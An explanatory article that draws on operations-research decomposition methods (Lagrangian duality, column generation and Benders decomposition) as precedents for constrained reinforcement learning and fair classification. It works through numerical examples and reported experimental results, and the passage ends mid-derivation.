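# Operations research decomposition methods as precedents for constrained AI training

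## What is a constrained training problem?

In a constrained training problem, a developer trains a model to do as well as possible on one measure while keeping other measures within set limits. For example, a warehouse robot should move goods quickly, but its expected number of collisions must not exceed a set limit. A bank wants a classifier that predicts defaults accurately, with approval rates that differ little between groups of applicants. A language model should help its users while rarely producing harmful text. Ordinary training has no way to include such limits because it only raises or lowers a single number.

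Researchers in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under scarce resources, have worked on problems of this kind since about 1960. They usually split a large constrained problem in two. A small coordinating problem, the master problem, keeps track of the limits and puts prices on them. The subproblem has these prices in place of the limits, and an existing algorithm can solve it. Machine-learning researchers now do the same with training as the subproblem, often under other names. It is harder to say how much of the old theory holds when the existing algorithm is neural network training, which returns a decent answer rather than the best one. The answer depends mostly on a few facts about linear programming.

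### A linear programme and its dual

A linear programme is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Suppose a team has trained three policies for a delivery robot, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and knows the expected reward and expected cost of each per episode:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
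| Medium | 6 | 4 |

Expected cost may not exceed 4. Fast breaks the limit, and Medium is the better of the other two. But the team can also draw one of the policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end, which makes a mixture policy. Write f, s and m for the probabilities of Fast, Slow and Medium. The problem is then a linear programme:

> maximise 10f + 4s + 6m
>
> subject to 8f + 4m ≤ 4, f + s + m = 1, and f, s, m ≥ 0

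An even mixture of Fast and Slow has an expected cost of 4 and an expected reward of 7, which is one more than Medium's reward. To show that no other mixture does better, we need an upper bound on the reward any mixture could achieve.

Iancu (2024), in *Lectures 4-5-6*, a set of Stanford notes on duality, gets such bounds by relaxing constraints. Dropping the cost limit altogether gives a best reward of 10, so the constrained optimum is at most 10. That is true but loose. A tighter bound comes from removing the limit and charging for breaking it, at a price of λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost above 4, with a credit at the same rate for staying below. The price λ is the multiplier. Fast now has a penalised value of 10 − 4λ, Slow has 4 + 4λ, and Medium, which sits exactly on the limit, has 6 at any price. The largest of these is the dual function:

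> d(λ) = max(10 − 4λ, 4 + 4λ, 6)

A mixture that respects the limit earns a credit or nothing, so its penalised value is at least its reward. No mixture can have a penalised value above d(λ), because a mixture only averages the values of its members. Therefore d(λ) is never below the constrained optimum, whatever the multiplier, a result called weak duality. Freund (2004) proves it in one line in *Applied Lagrange Duality for Constrained Optimization*, and Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization* that it also holds for non-convex problems. The bound is 8 at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and 7 at λ = 0.75. The even mixture reaches 7, so the bound at λ = 0.75 proves that it is optimal.

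The search for the lowest bound is the dual problem, and for a linear programme it is another linear programme. Here it has one inequality for each policy:

> minimise 4λ + v
>
> subject to 8λ + v ≥ 10, v ≥ 4, 4λ + v ≥ 6, and λ ≥ 0

The solution is λ = 0.75 and v = 4, with value 7. The two optimal values match because of strong duality. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and their values are equal. Iancu derives this from Farkas' lemma, a result about when a system of linear equations has a non-negative solution. Strong duality also implies complementary slackness. At the optimum, a limit has a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality, and a policy has positive probability only if it ties for the highest penalised value. At λ = 0.75, Fast and Slow tie at 7 while Medium is at 6, so Medium has probability zero.

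The multiplier is also the constraint's shadow price, which is the reward gained per unit of extra limit. If the team raises the limit from 4 to 5, it can run Fast in five episodes out of eight, and the reward rises by 0.75 to 7.75. This rate is the same for any limit between 0 and 8. At 8 the team can use Fast in every episode, so raising the limit further leaves the reward at 10. For an increase that goes past 8, the multiplier gives only an upper bound on the gain. Raising the limit from 4 to 12, for example, adds 3 to the reward, while the bound is 6.

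All of this depends on allowing mixtures. If the team must pick a single policy, the true optimum falls to 6, but the dual function is unchanged and its lowest value is still 7. The difference of 1 is a duality gap. Freund explains the gap with a picture that plots each policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The dual problem amounts to finding a straight line that lies on or above all the points and crosses the vertical line at cost 4 as low as possible. That line runs through Slow and Fast and passes above Medium. Mixtures fill in the triangle between the three points, so one of them lies on the line at cost 4. Without mixtures, no policy lies there, and no multiplier makes Medium the best choice.

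### Complicating constraints

Decomposition methods are needed when there are too many candidate policies to list and removing only one or two constraints would make the problem easy. Operations researchers call these constraints "complicating".

*A Primer in Column Generation* (Desrosiers and Lübbecke, 2005) begins with the problem of finding the cheapest route that crosses a six-node network in at most 14 units of time. Any textbook shortest-path algorithm can solve the problem without the time limit, even on enormous networks, but the limit makes it NP-hard, which means that nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. The network has nine routes, three of them too slow, and the best route within the limit costs 13. If the planner may mix routes, the lowest cost drops to 7, with one fifth of the weight on a route that costs 15 and takes 10 units of time, and four fifths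 on one that costs 5 and takes 15. The second route exceeds the time limit when used alone, just as Fast exceeds the cost limit.

Moving the time limit into the objective makes the problem easy again. Each link in the network is now weighted by its monetary cost plus a multiplier times its travel time, and the shortest-path algorithm runs as before. Freund applies the same method to two departments that could plan independently if they did not share a budget. Charging each department in the objective for the budget it uses splits the joint problem into two separate ones.

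In reinforcement learning, the easy problem is ordinary unconstrained training, and the safety limit is the complicating constraint. Theorists often assume a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns the best policy for any fixed multipliers. A shortest-path algorithm is such an oracle, but a training run may not be close enough to one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step, a system is in some state and an agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it puts all the probability on a single action in each state. Every step yields a reward. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t for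 some discount factor γ below 1.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, which accumulate in the same way. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that maximises users' data rate while keeping total energy use within a budget. The limit applies to the expected cost, so the even mixture of Fast and Slow is feasible even though half of all episodes cost 8, twice the limit.

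*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities and that the set of permitted policies is not convex. A change of variables removes this difficulty. Let x(s, a), the occupancy measure, be the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The expected reward is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The expected cost is the same sum with the cost c(s, a) in place of r(s, a). Both are linear in x.

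Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, either from the start of an episode or from a transition out of another state. With ρ(s′) for the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities, the condition for every state s′ is

> Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

together with x ≥ 0. These flow equations are linear as well, and any x that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover the policy, divide: the probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) over the total for that state. So the CMDP is a linear programme. Maximise the reward sum, subject to the flow equations and one linear inequality for each cost limit.

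A problem with 20 states and five actions in each has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, but the programme has only 100 unknowns. For a robot that sees camera images, or a language model whose state is the text so far, the programme is still far too large to write down, so developers have to search over policies directly. The problem still has its linear structure, though, and the decomposition methods' guarantees come from it. Because reward and cost add up over the same steps, moving a cost limit into the objective only changes the reward at each step from r to r − λc, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process.

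### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. The optimum of a linear programme lies at a corner of the feasible set, and a corner has at most as many positive unknowns as the programme has constraint rows, not counting the sign conditions. Without cost limits, the programme has one row per state. If every state has some chance of being the start, each state needs at least one positive unknown, so each has exactly one. The policy therefore takes one action per state and is deterministic. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) explain this correspondence between corners and deterministic policies. A cost limit cuts through the feasible set and creates new corners. It also adds a row, which allows one more positive unknown, so the policy may have to randomise between two actions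 in one state.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives the general result that, in a problem with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The classical bound on the number of deterministic policies needed is M + 1. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for long-run average costs by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum. With a single cost limit, two policies are enough, as they were with Fast and Slow.

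A two-state example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows how much randomising can help. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. An agent in the right state stays there and earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected value of the second reward may not fall below zero. If three in four episodes start on the left, always moving violates the constraint, and always staying gives an expected main reward of 0.25. Staying with probability two thirds meets the constraint exactly and doubles the expected main reward to 0.5. The best probability depends on where episodes start, which never happens without constraints.

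Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem computationally harder, and the post shows that even deciding whether a deterministic policy within the limits exists is NP-hard. The proof turns a directed graph into a decision process in which every action follows an edge, and each departure from a chosen vertex earns one unit of reward. Two constraints force the discounted total reward to a particular value, which a deterministic policy can reach only by visiting every vertex exactly once before returning to the chosen one. Finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. The post also notes that randomised policies can be difficult to justify, because they raise questions about accountability when chance decides what each customer sees or how a car drives.

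A team that doesn't want to draw a whole policy at random can use a single stochastic policy instead. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), which plans routes for a robot that must avoid hidden sensors, uses the fact that every mixture of deterministic policies has the same visit frequencies as some stochastic policy, and vice versa. The team can convert the even mixture by averaging the occupancy measures of Fast and Slow and dividing as before. Averaging their action probabilities directly generally gives a different policy, because Fast and Slow spend their time in different states.

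Knowing the multiplier does not settle which policy to use. At 0.75, the penalised reward is an ordinary reward, and training on it may return Fast, at twice the permitted cost, or Slow, at four sevenths of the achievable reward. Both policies and every mixture of them are optimal for the penalised problem, but only the equal mixture solves the original. The post takes this as evidence against a strong reading of Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, on which a single reward function suffices for whatever one wants an agent to do. The coordinator therefore needs mixing weights as well as the correct multiplier, and has to get them from another source.

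### When the multipliers stay bounded

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the lowest value of the dual function equals the constrained optimum of a CMDP, provided the rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds. In a CMDP, the Slater condition requires a policy that stays strictly within every limit. The main step of the proof is again mixing. An equal mix of the best policies for two different limits earns the average of their rewards and meets the average of the limits. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, like the line 4 + 0.75 × limit in the example, and this concavity makes the duality gap zero.

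Strong duality in a plain linear programme needs only a feasible solution, so a small CMDP doesn't need the Slater condition for that purpose. The condition is still useful because it bounds the multipliers. Ding and colleagues show that if some policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the gap between the optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by ξ. Slow has a reward gap of 3 and a margin of 4, so the bound is 0.75, which in this case equals the optimal multiplier.

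If we set the limit to zero, Slow still meets it, but no policy meets it with room to spare. The optimum is 4, the dual function also reaches 4, and every multiplier from 0.75 upwards is optimal. A method that raises the multiplier whenever the limit is violated therefore has no upper bound at which to stop. Ding and colleagues call strict feasibility a mild condition, since designers usually know of some strictly feasible policy beforehand. That seems fair for an energy budget, but less obviously so for a rule that some harm must never occur, because the natural limit is zero and no policy can go below it.

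### Fairness limits

Classifiers have no states or transitions, but common fairness requirements lead to the same structure. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) covers two of them. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. This rules out even a perfect classifier when the true labels are correlated with group membership. Equalized odds avoids this flaw by requiring equal rates separately among people whose true label is positive and among those whose true label is negative. In lending, for example, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In practice, a small tolerance replaces exact equality.

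Neither requirement is linear in the weights of a neural network. If the developer can draw a classifier at random for each prediction, both become linear in the probabilities of choosing each classifier. Suppose one classifier has an error of 10% and approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and a second has an error of 16% and no gap. An even mixture has an error of 13% and a gap of 10 points. Because the error and the gap are both averages over the classifiers, the best distribution solves a linear programme, in which the classifiers correspond to Fast and Slow above.

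Some fairness definitions do not fit this form. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved people turn out to be good risks in every group. The set of approved people changes with the classifier, so the rate for a mixture of classifiers is not generally the average of their rates. If one classifier approves 10 applicants, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay, their rates are 90% and 50%. An even mixture of the two has a rate of 54%, not the average of 70%. Agarwal and colleagues exclude calibration for the same reason. CMDPs have a similar problem with limits on quantities that are not linear in the occupancy measure.

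### Four ways to coordinate

Four methods from operations research and related fields use this linear structure. Each alternates between a coordinator and a subproblem, and in constrained training the subproblem is nearly the same every time: find the best policy or classifier for the current Lagrange multipliers. The methods differ in how much information the coordinator keeps from earlier rounds. In column generation, each policy the subproblem returns becomes a column of the master problem, with its reward and constraint values as entries. In Benders decomposition, it becomes a cut, a linear inequality that rules out values already shown to be impossible. Lagrangian relaxation in its simplest form keeps only the current multipliers.

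| Method | What the coordinator holds | What the subproblem returns | What each round adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column generation | A linear programme over the policies found so far, which sets mixing weights and multipliers | The policy with the highest penalised reward | One column |
| Benders decomposition | Trial values for the variables it controls, and all cuts so far | The best policy at those values | One cut |
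| Lagrangian relaxation | The current multipliers | The policy with the highest penalised reward | Nothing stored; each multiplier rises if its limit is broken and falls if there is slack |
| Multiplicative weights | One positive weight per constraint, and a running average of past answers | The best policy or classifier at the current weights | A rescaling of each weight according to the violation, and one more member of the average |

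## How does column generation build a policy that meets a limit?

Column generation solves linear programmes that have too many unknowns to list. It starts with a few of them and adds another only if it would improve the solution. In constrained training, the unknowns are the probabilities given to each possible policy in a mixture, so a team can begin with one trained policy and train another in each round.

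Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, explained the idea with a firm whose departments share resources. A coordinator sets prices for the shared resources, and each manager proposes the best plan for one department at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mix of all the plans proposed so far that respects the firm's overall limits. This mix implies new prices, and the managers plan again. The process ends after a finite number of rounds, and the coordinator never has to know the departments' internal constraints. In constrained training, a training algorithm takes the place of the managers, and the plans are policies.

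*Selected Topics in Column Generation* (Lübbecke and Desrosiers, 2005) traces the first practical use of column generation to Gilmore and Gomory's work on cutting paper in the early 1960s. A mill has to cut wide rolls into the narrower widths that customers ordered, using as few rolls as possible. Each column is a pattern for cutting one roll, and there can be too many patterns to list. But once every width has a value, the mill can find the most valuable pattern without listing them all, because choosing which widths to fit on a roll is a knapsack problem, for which good algorithms exist.

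### The master problem and the pricing problem

Write R(π) and C(π) for the expected reward and cost of policy π, x(π) for its probability in the mixture, and L for the limit. The full master problem is

> maximise Σ R(π) x(π)
>
> subject to Σ C(π) x(π) ≤ L, Σ x(π) = 1, and x ≥ 0

The restricted master problem is the same programme with only the policies found so far. It is small because each policy enters it as two numbers, however large its network is. Solving it gives the best mixing weights for these policies. It also gives two dual values, the multiplier λ for the limit and v for the requirement that the weights sum to one.

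The dual values show whether another policy would help. Moving a little probability to policy π earns R(π) per unit of probability. It also uses C(π) of the limit, which is worth λ per unit, and it takes probability away from the current mixture, which is worth v. The net gain is the policy's reduced cost:

> R(π) − λC(π) − v

The term "reduced cost" comes from minimisation problems. Here a high reduced cost is good, and only a policy with a positive reduced cost can improve the mixture.

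The pricing problem is to find the policy with the highest reduced cost. Since v is the same for every policy, this means maximising R(π) − λC(π), which is ordinary training with the reward r − λc at each step. If the best policy has a positive reduced cost, it becomes a new column and the team solves the master problem again. If not, the current mixture is optimal among all policies, including those nobody has trained.

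Suppose the team from the delivery-robot example has trained only Slow, which earns 4 at no cost. The limit of 4 is slack, so the multiplier is 0 and v is 4. Training at multiplier 0 ignores the cost and returns Fast, with a reduced cost of 10 − 0 − 4 = 6. Solving the master problem again gives an even mix of Slow and Fast with a reward of 7, a multiplier λ of 0.75 and v = 4. At this multiplier, the penalised rewards are 10 − 6 = 4 for Fast, 4 for Slow and 6 − 3 = 3 for Medium. None exceeds v, so no reduced cost is positive and the method stops.

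| Round | Policies in the master | Best mixture | λ | v | Highest reduced cost | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Slow only | 0 | 4 | 6 (Fast) | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | Slow, Fast | Half each | 0.75 | 4 | 0 (Fast and Slow) | 7 | 7 |

The master problem also supplies the mixing weights, which the multiplier alone does not determine.

If the team had started with Fast alone, the restricted master would have had no solution. Lübbecke's *Column Generation* (2010) describes a remedy called Farkas pricing, which sets all rewards to zero in the pricing problem. With one limit, this means training a policy to minimize the cost. If even that policy exceeds the limit, no mixture can meet it. With several limits, the linear-programming solver returns cost weights that prove the current policies cannot meet all the limits together. Training a policy to minimize the weighted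 cost either finds one that invalidates the proof or shows that the limits are incompatible.

### Bounds and guarantees

Each round gives a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable reward. The lower bound is the reward of the current mixture, since that mixture meets the limit. The upper bound is that reward plus the highest reduced cost. The probabilities sum to one, so no change to the mixture can gain more than that. In the example, the upper bound is 4 + 6 = 10 in the first round and 7 + 0 = 7 in the second.

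Lübbecke and Desrosiers show that this upper bound equals the Lagrangian bound, which is the value of the dual function at the current multiplier. The upper bound can rise from one round to the next, so the team should keep the lowest value so far. The team can stop once the two bounds are close enough for its purposes.

Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, prove that the method reaches an optimal mixture in finitely many rounds. At the master's optimum, no policy already in the master has a positive reduced cost, so any policy that does must be new. Their problems have finitely many time steps, actions and observations, and therefore finitely many distinct columns. The method must eventually run out of new policies to add, and the mixture is then optimal. The proof requires an exact best-response oracle. Lübbecke adds the usual condition that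 the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programmes, must not cycle through the same solutions forever.

A guarantee that column generation will finish in a finite number of steps is weak, because even a small problem can have trillions of deterministic policies. A stronger result holds in theory. If an algorithm solves the pricing problem in polynomial time, then the ellipsoid method, another algorithm for linear programmes, solves the full master problem in polynomial time too.

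With K limits, the final mixture gives positive probability to at most K + 1 policies if it is a corner solution, because the master problem has one row for each limit and one for the sum of the probabilities. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, credit Feinberg and Shwartz with this classical bound for discounted problems in which some policy meets all the limits. Each policy in the mixture can also be stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step.

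For problems with finitely many states and actions, Denardo and colleagues add that the policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in only one state. Their algorithm starts from the occupancy measure of an optimal stochastic policy. It picks a deterministic policy that uses only actions the stochastic policy takes, and gives it as much weight as the occupancy measure allows. Subtracting this share leaves at least one of those actions with no weight in some state. The algorithm switches to another action there and repeats the step until no weight is left in the occupancy measure. Column generation does not favor similar policies, so the two it mixes may behave differently in every state.

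### Early work on Markov decision problems

Dantzig and Wolfe applied their method to Markov decision problems almost immediately. In the main example of *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (Wolfe and Dantzig, 1959), the state is the stock level of an item. In each state, the planner chooses a probability distribution for the next stock level from a permitted set, each with a known cost. The planner aims to minimise the long-run average cost. The linear programme has one more row than there are states, but a column for every permitted distribution in every state.

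Pricing splits into a separate problem for each state. If the permitted distributions form a list, the planner searches it. If linear inequalities describe them, the planner solves a small linear programme. In *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (journal version 1962), Wolfe and Dantzig prove that the procedure ends after finitely many steps and that some optimal solution uses a single distribution in each state.

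A column in this work is one state's transition distribution, not a whole policy, and the problem has no side limits. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972), by Derman and Veinott, minimises the long-run average cost and adds limits as linear conditions on how often each state and action occur together. Earlier algorithms required the process to settle into at most one closed group of states under every deterministic policy. When there can be several such groups, the long-run frequencies may depend on where the process starts. Derman and Veinott removed this requirement by using Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, a form of column generation.

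### Pricing with an approximate solver

Walraven and Spaan study agents that receive only noisy signals about the state. Such an agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Even without a cost limit, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so exact pricing is only practical for tiny problems. Their work is therefore more informative about neural training than the classical applications, where the pricing problem is usually easy.

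Yost and Washburn proposed column generation for these problems in 2000, using exact solvers. Walraven and Spaan point out that an approximate solver may miss the policy with the highest reduced cost. The multiplier can then stop changing before the mixture is optimal, and the upper bound may be false. Suppose that training at multiplier 0 in the robot example returns Medium when it should return Fast. The computed upper bound is then 6, although the true optimum is 7. The next master problem puts all the probability on Medium and may set the multiplier to 0 again. If training returns Medium a second time, its reduced cost is 0 and the method stops at 6, which the false upper bound makes look optimal.

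Walraven and Spaan repair the bound by using a solver that also computes an upper limit on the penalised reward of any policy. Putting this upper limit in the formula makes the bound valid again, though looser. They give the solver a short time limit at first, because policies trained at early multipliers may not appear in the final mixture, and raise it whenever the multiplier stops changing. They also convert each policy into a graph from which they can compute its expected reward and cost exactly, so the master problem contains correct values even when the policies are suboptimal.

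Tests of the method used robots that earn a reward of 1,000 for reaching a goal within ten steps, with a limit on the expected number of moves. The comparison method, CALP, solves a linear programme over a growing set of beliefs. Both methods found optimal solutions in less than half a second in the two smallest mazes, but their results differed clearly in the larger ones. The gap in the table is the difference between each method's upper bound and the reward it achieved.

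| Maze | Expected moves allowed | Reward, column generation | Gap | Reward, CALP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze20 | 1 | 60.22 | 0.01 | 46.73 | 44.62 |
| Maze20 | 4 | 182.49 | 14.48 | 62.01 | 199.29 |
| Hallway | 1 | 110.88 | 77.37 | 42.82 | 165.00 |
| Hallway | 4 | 240.16 | 102.25 | 88.71 | 313.80 |

Column generation was nearly optimal on Maze20, but on Hallway it still had large gaps between its policies' reward and the upper bounds after about 17 minutes. When Hallway allowed four moves, the bounds show only that the policy earned at least about 70% of the optimal reward. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from poor policies and how much from loose upper bounds.

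The method also handles several agents that share one limit, such as bridges that a road authority maintains from a common budget. At a fixed multiplier, the bridges are independent, so each has its own pricing problem and these can be solved in parallel. The master problem has one row for the budget and one for each bridge, so a basic solution uses at most one more policy than there are bridges. Since every bridge needs at least one policy, at most one bridge randomises between two.

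The gap was 0.15% of the reward with six bridges and a fifth of the budget that unconstrained maintenance would use. The expected cost matched the budget of 572 almost exactly, but its standard deviation was 82, so a single run can go well over budget.

### Inventories with a thousand products

*Optimizing multi-item slow-moving inventory using constrained Markov decision processes and column generation* (Thevenin, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) plans orders for up to 1,000 products at once. Each product has its own decision process, in which the state is the stock level and the action is the quantity to order. The products must jointly meet targets, such as an average probability of at least 95% that an item does not run out. A column is an ordering policy for one product.

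When the policies may randomise, column generation is slower than solving the whole linear programme directly. On the instances that both methods could solve, column generation took 878 seconds on average, while the direct method took 167 seconds and gave the same or slightly better results. This agrees with Lübbecke's judgement that column generation "never became competitive" for ordinary linear programmes, apart from special cases. A team that can write down the full programme for its CMDP should probably solve it directly. Column generation may still be useful in training because nobody can write down the full programme for a neural policy.

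The comparison changes when each product must have one deterministic policy, as planners usually want. The master problem's variables then select whole policies and can only be 0 or 1. Branch-and-price handles this by running column generation inside a tree search, where each branch permits or forbids an action. Lübbecke and Desrosiers regard such integer problems as column generation's great success.

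On a problem with 1,000 slow-selling products, long delivery times and stock levels grouped into tens, the direct solver ran for 105 minutes and returned a plan that cost 42% more than the best known one. Branch-and-price came within 0.5% of the best known cost in 64 minutes. The direct solver was often better on smaller instances.

Only a version with approximate pricing handled every instance, including one with 115 million state-action pairs. This version searches among simple rules that refill the stock to an upper level whenever it falls to a lower one, and it estimates each rule's cost from 1,000 simulated histories. Training a neural policy and testing it in simulation is similar because the optimisation is also inexact and the costs are also estimates.

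Thevenin and colleagues also tested the plans on an industrial partner's data. Each plan filled 95% of demand under its own demand model. On later data, the plans based on past demand frequencies filled 94.0%, and those based on a fitted distribution with many zero-demand periods filled 90.4%. The partner's existing method filled 87.3% when it assumed normal demand and 83.7% when it assumed Poisson demand. A mixture that meets its limit in the master problem can therefore miss it by a wide margin if the numbers in the columns are wrong.

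### Slow convergence near the optimum

Column generation usually gets close to the optimum quickly but then needs many more rounds to reach it, a pattern operations researchers call tailing off. Lübbecke and Desrosiers write that the theory only partly explains this. One cause is that the multipliers often swing widely between rounds, and policies trained at extreme multipliers may be useless for the final mixture. The usual remedies keep new multipliers close to earlier ones that gave good bounds.

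Degeneracy makes this worse. A solution of the master problem is degenerate if it gives positive probability to fewer policies than there are rows that hold with equality. The multipliers may then not be unique, and if they aren't, the solver returns one set more or less arbitrarily.

The robot example shows the effect if the team starts with Medium. Medium's cost equals the limit of 4, so both rows hold with equality, but only one policy has positive probability. Every multiplier from 0 upwards is then optimal for the restricted master's dual. A simplex solver returns the corner at 0, and training with that multiplier returns Fast. Adding Fast leaves the reward at 6, because any mixture of Medium and Fast breaks the limit. Every multiplier from 1 upwards is now optimal, and the solver returns 1. Training then finds Slow, and the reward reaches 7 only in the third master problem.

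The team has made three training runs after the initial policy, including the final check. It needed two when it started from Slow, which earns less. Lübbecke and Desrosiers report that in practice, even an excellent starting solution to an integer problem can similarly slow down the solution of the linear programme.

Tailing off matters less to a team that doesn't need the exact optimum. In integer programming, practitioners often stop adding columns when progress slows and continue with the tree search. In constrained training, reward measurements contain errors, so further rounds have little value once the gap between valid bounds is smaller than those errors.

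### Boosting by column generation

Machine learning researchers adopted column generation long before the current work on constrained training. Boosting builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones, such as small decision trees, by giving each a weighted vote. LPBoost, which Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor published in 2002, chooses these weights with a linear programme. The programme maximises the margin by which the vote classifies training examples correctly, with a penalty for examples that fall short of that margin.

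Each weak classifier is a column, and each training example gives a constraint. The multipliers are weights on the examples, and they are higher for examples on which the current vote does badly. Pricing means training a weak classifier on the weighted examples. The method stops when the new classifier does no better on them than those already in the vote. After each addition, the linear programme recomputes all the voting weights, whereas AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, leaves earlier weights unchanged.

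LPBoost works well with column generation because weak classifiers take little compute to train. If the training algorithm is a heuristic, as it is for most decision trees, the stopping test shows only that this algorithm found nothing better.

### When every pricing call is a training run

In constrained training, pricing takes nearly all the time. Solving a master problem with a few limits and a few dozen policies takes a fraction of a second, while training a large policy may take days. The number of rounds therefore matters most.

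In the bridge experiments, column generation seems to have taken no more than about five rounds per instance, because the running times are close to whole multiples of the initial time limit for each pricing call (60 seconds per bridge), and the largest multiple is five. But those problems had only one limit to meet. With ten limits, the optimal mixture may need eleven policies, so a team that starts with one policy and adds one per run would need at least ten more runs. Lagrangian methods that adjust the multipliers during training need only one run, though they don't produce mixing weights in the same way.

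Several techniques reduce the computation required. Lübbecke and Desrosiers stress that any column with a positive reduced cost is useful, so an approximate answer to the pricing problem is enough until the last round. A team can therefore keep the early training runs short, as Walraven and Spaan do with their solver, and start each run from an earlier policy. Lübbecke also recommends adding several columns per round when the pricing algorithm produces more than one solution. A training run already produces several, because every saved checkpoint is a policy, and adding one to the master problem requires only evaluating its reward and costs.

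Old policies also remain useful when the requirements change. If the team raises the cost limit from 4 to 5, it only has to solve the master problem again with Slow and Fast. The multiplier is still 0.75, so the earlier pricing result still applies, and the new mixture is optimal without further training.

The final run's computation is the hardest to reduce because the run has to be exact. It adds no policy to the mixture and only proves that no better one exists. In the robot example, this was one of the two runs after Slow. Neural network training cannot provide such a proof, so a team that uses it would spend computation on the last run and learn only that the search had failed to find a better policy.

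## How does Benders decomposition find the costs and constraints that matter?

Unlike column generation, which adds unknowns, Benders decomposition starts with a few constraints and adds others that the current solution violates. Most constraints in a large problem don't affect the optimum, so the method can usually stop long before it has added them all.

Benders published the method in 1962 for problems in which a few variables, such as whole-number decisions about what to build, make the rest hard to solve. Once the coordinator fixes those variables, an ordinary linear programme remains. Solving it gives the best result at the fixed values, and its multipliers give a bound on the result at all other values.

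### Optimality cuts and feasibility cuts

Suppose the delivery-robot team can choose its own limit L on expected cost, anywhere from 0 to 12, but must pay an insurer 0.5 units of reward for each unit of L. The coordinator proposes a limit, and the subproblem is to find the best mixture of policies within it. The dual of the subproblem is the same as before, with L in place of 4:

> minimise λL + v
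>
> subject to 8λ + v ≥ 10, v ≥ 4, 4λ + v ≥ 6, and λ ≥ 0

The limit L appears only in the dual objective. A pair (λ, v) that satisfies the dual constraints at one limit therefore satisfies them at every limit, and by weak duality no mixture can earn more than λL + v. This inequality is an optimality cut. The master problem maximises z − 0.5L, where z is an estimate of the reward that must satisfy all the cuts so far.

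| Round | Limit tried | Reward | Reward after insurance | New cut | Upper bound after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | z ≤ 4 + 0.75L | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 4 | z ≤ 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | none | 6 |

After the first cut, the master problem's best limit is 12, where the cut allows a reward of 13. The true reward there is 10, so the method adds a second cut. The best limit is then 8, where the true reward matches the master problem's estimate, and the method stops.

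If the coordinator proposes a limit that no policy can meet, the subproblem returns a feasibility cut. Suppose Slow had a cost of 1 and the coordinator tried a limit of 0. Adding ever larger multiples of λ = 1 and v = −1 to a dual solution would keep all the constraints satisfied while lowering the objective without bound. This direction gives the cut L − 1 ≥ 0, which removes every limit that is too low. Farkas pricing in column generation relies on the same kind of infeasibility proof.

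In *Benders' Decomposition Methods for Structured Optimization, including Stochastic Optimization*, Freund (2004) tests the method on a problem in which a planner chooses the capacities of four types of power plant before knowing which of 125 scenarios will occur. Once the capacities are fixed, each scenario can be solved separately. The simplex method took 5 minutes and 3 seconds to solve the whole problem. Benders decomposition took 3 minutes and 22 seconds with one cut per round, and 1 minute and 27 seconds with a separate cut for each scenario. The separate cuts reduced the number of rounds from 39 to 15, but the master problem had 1,875 cuts by the end. In both versions the bounds approached each other quickly at first and then very slowly, like the tailing off in column generation.

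### The same method on the dual problem

The similarity has a simple explanation. Freund notes that Benders decomposition is the same as Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition applied to the dual problem. To see this in the robot example, fix the limit at 4 again and let the coordinator propose multipliers. The subproblem is then ordinary training on the penalised reward. A policy with reward R and cost C gives the cut

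> d ≥ R + λ(4 − C)

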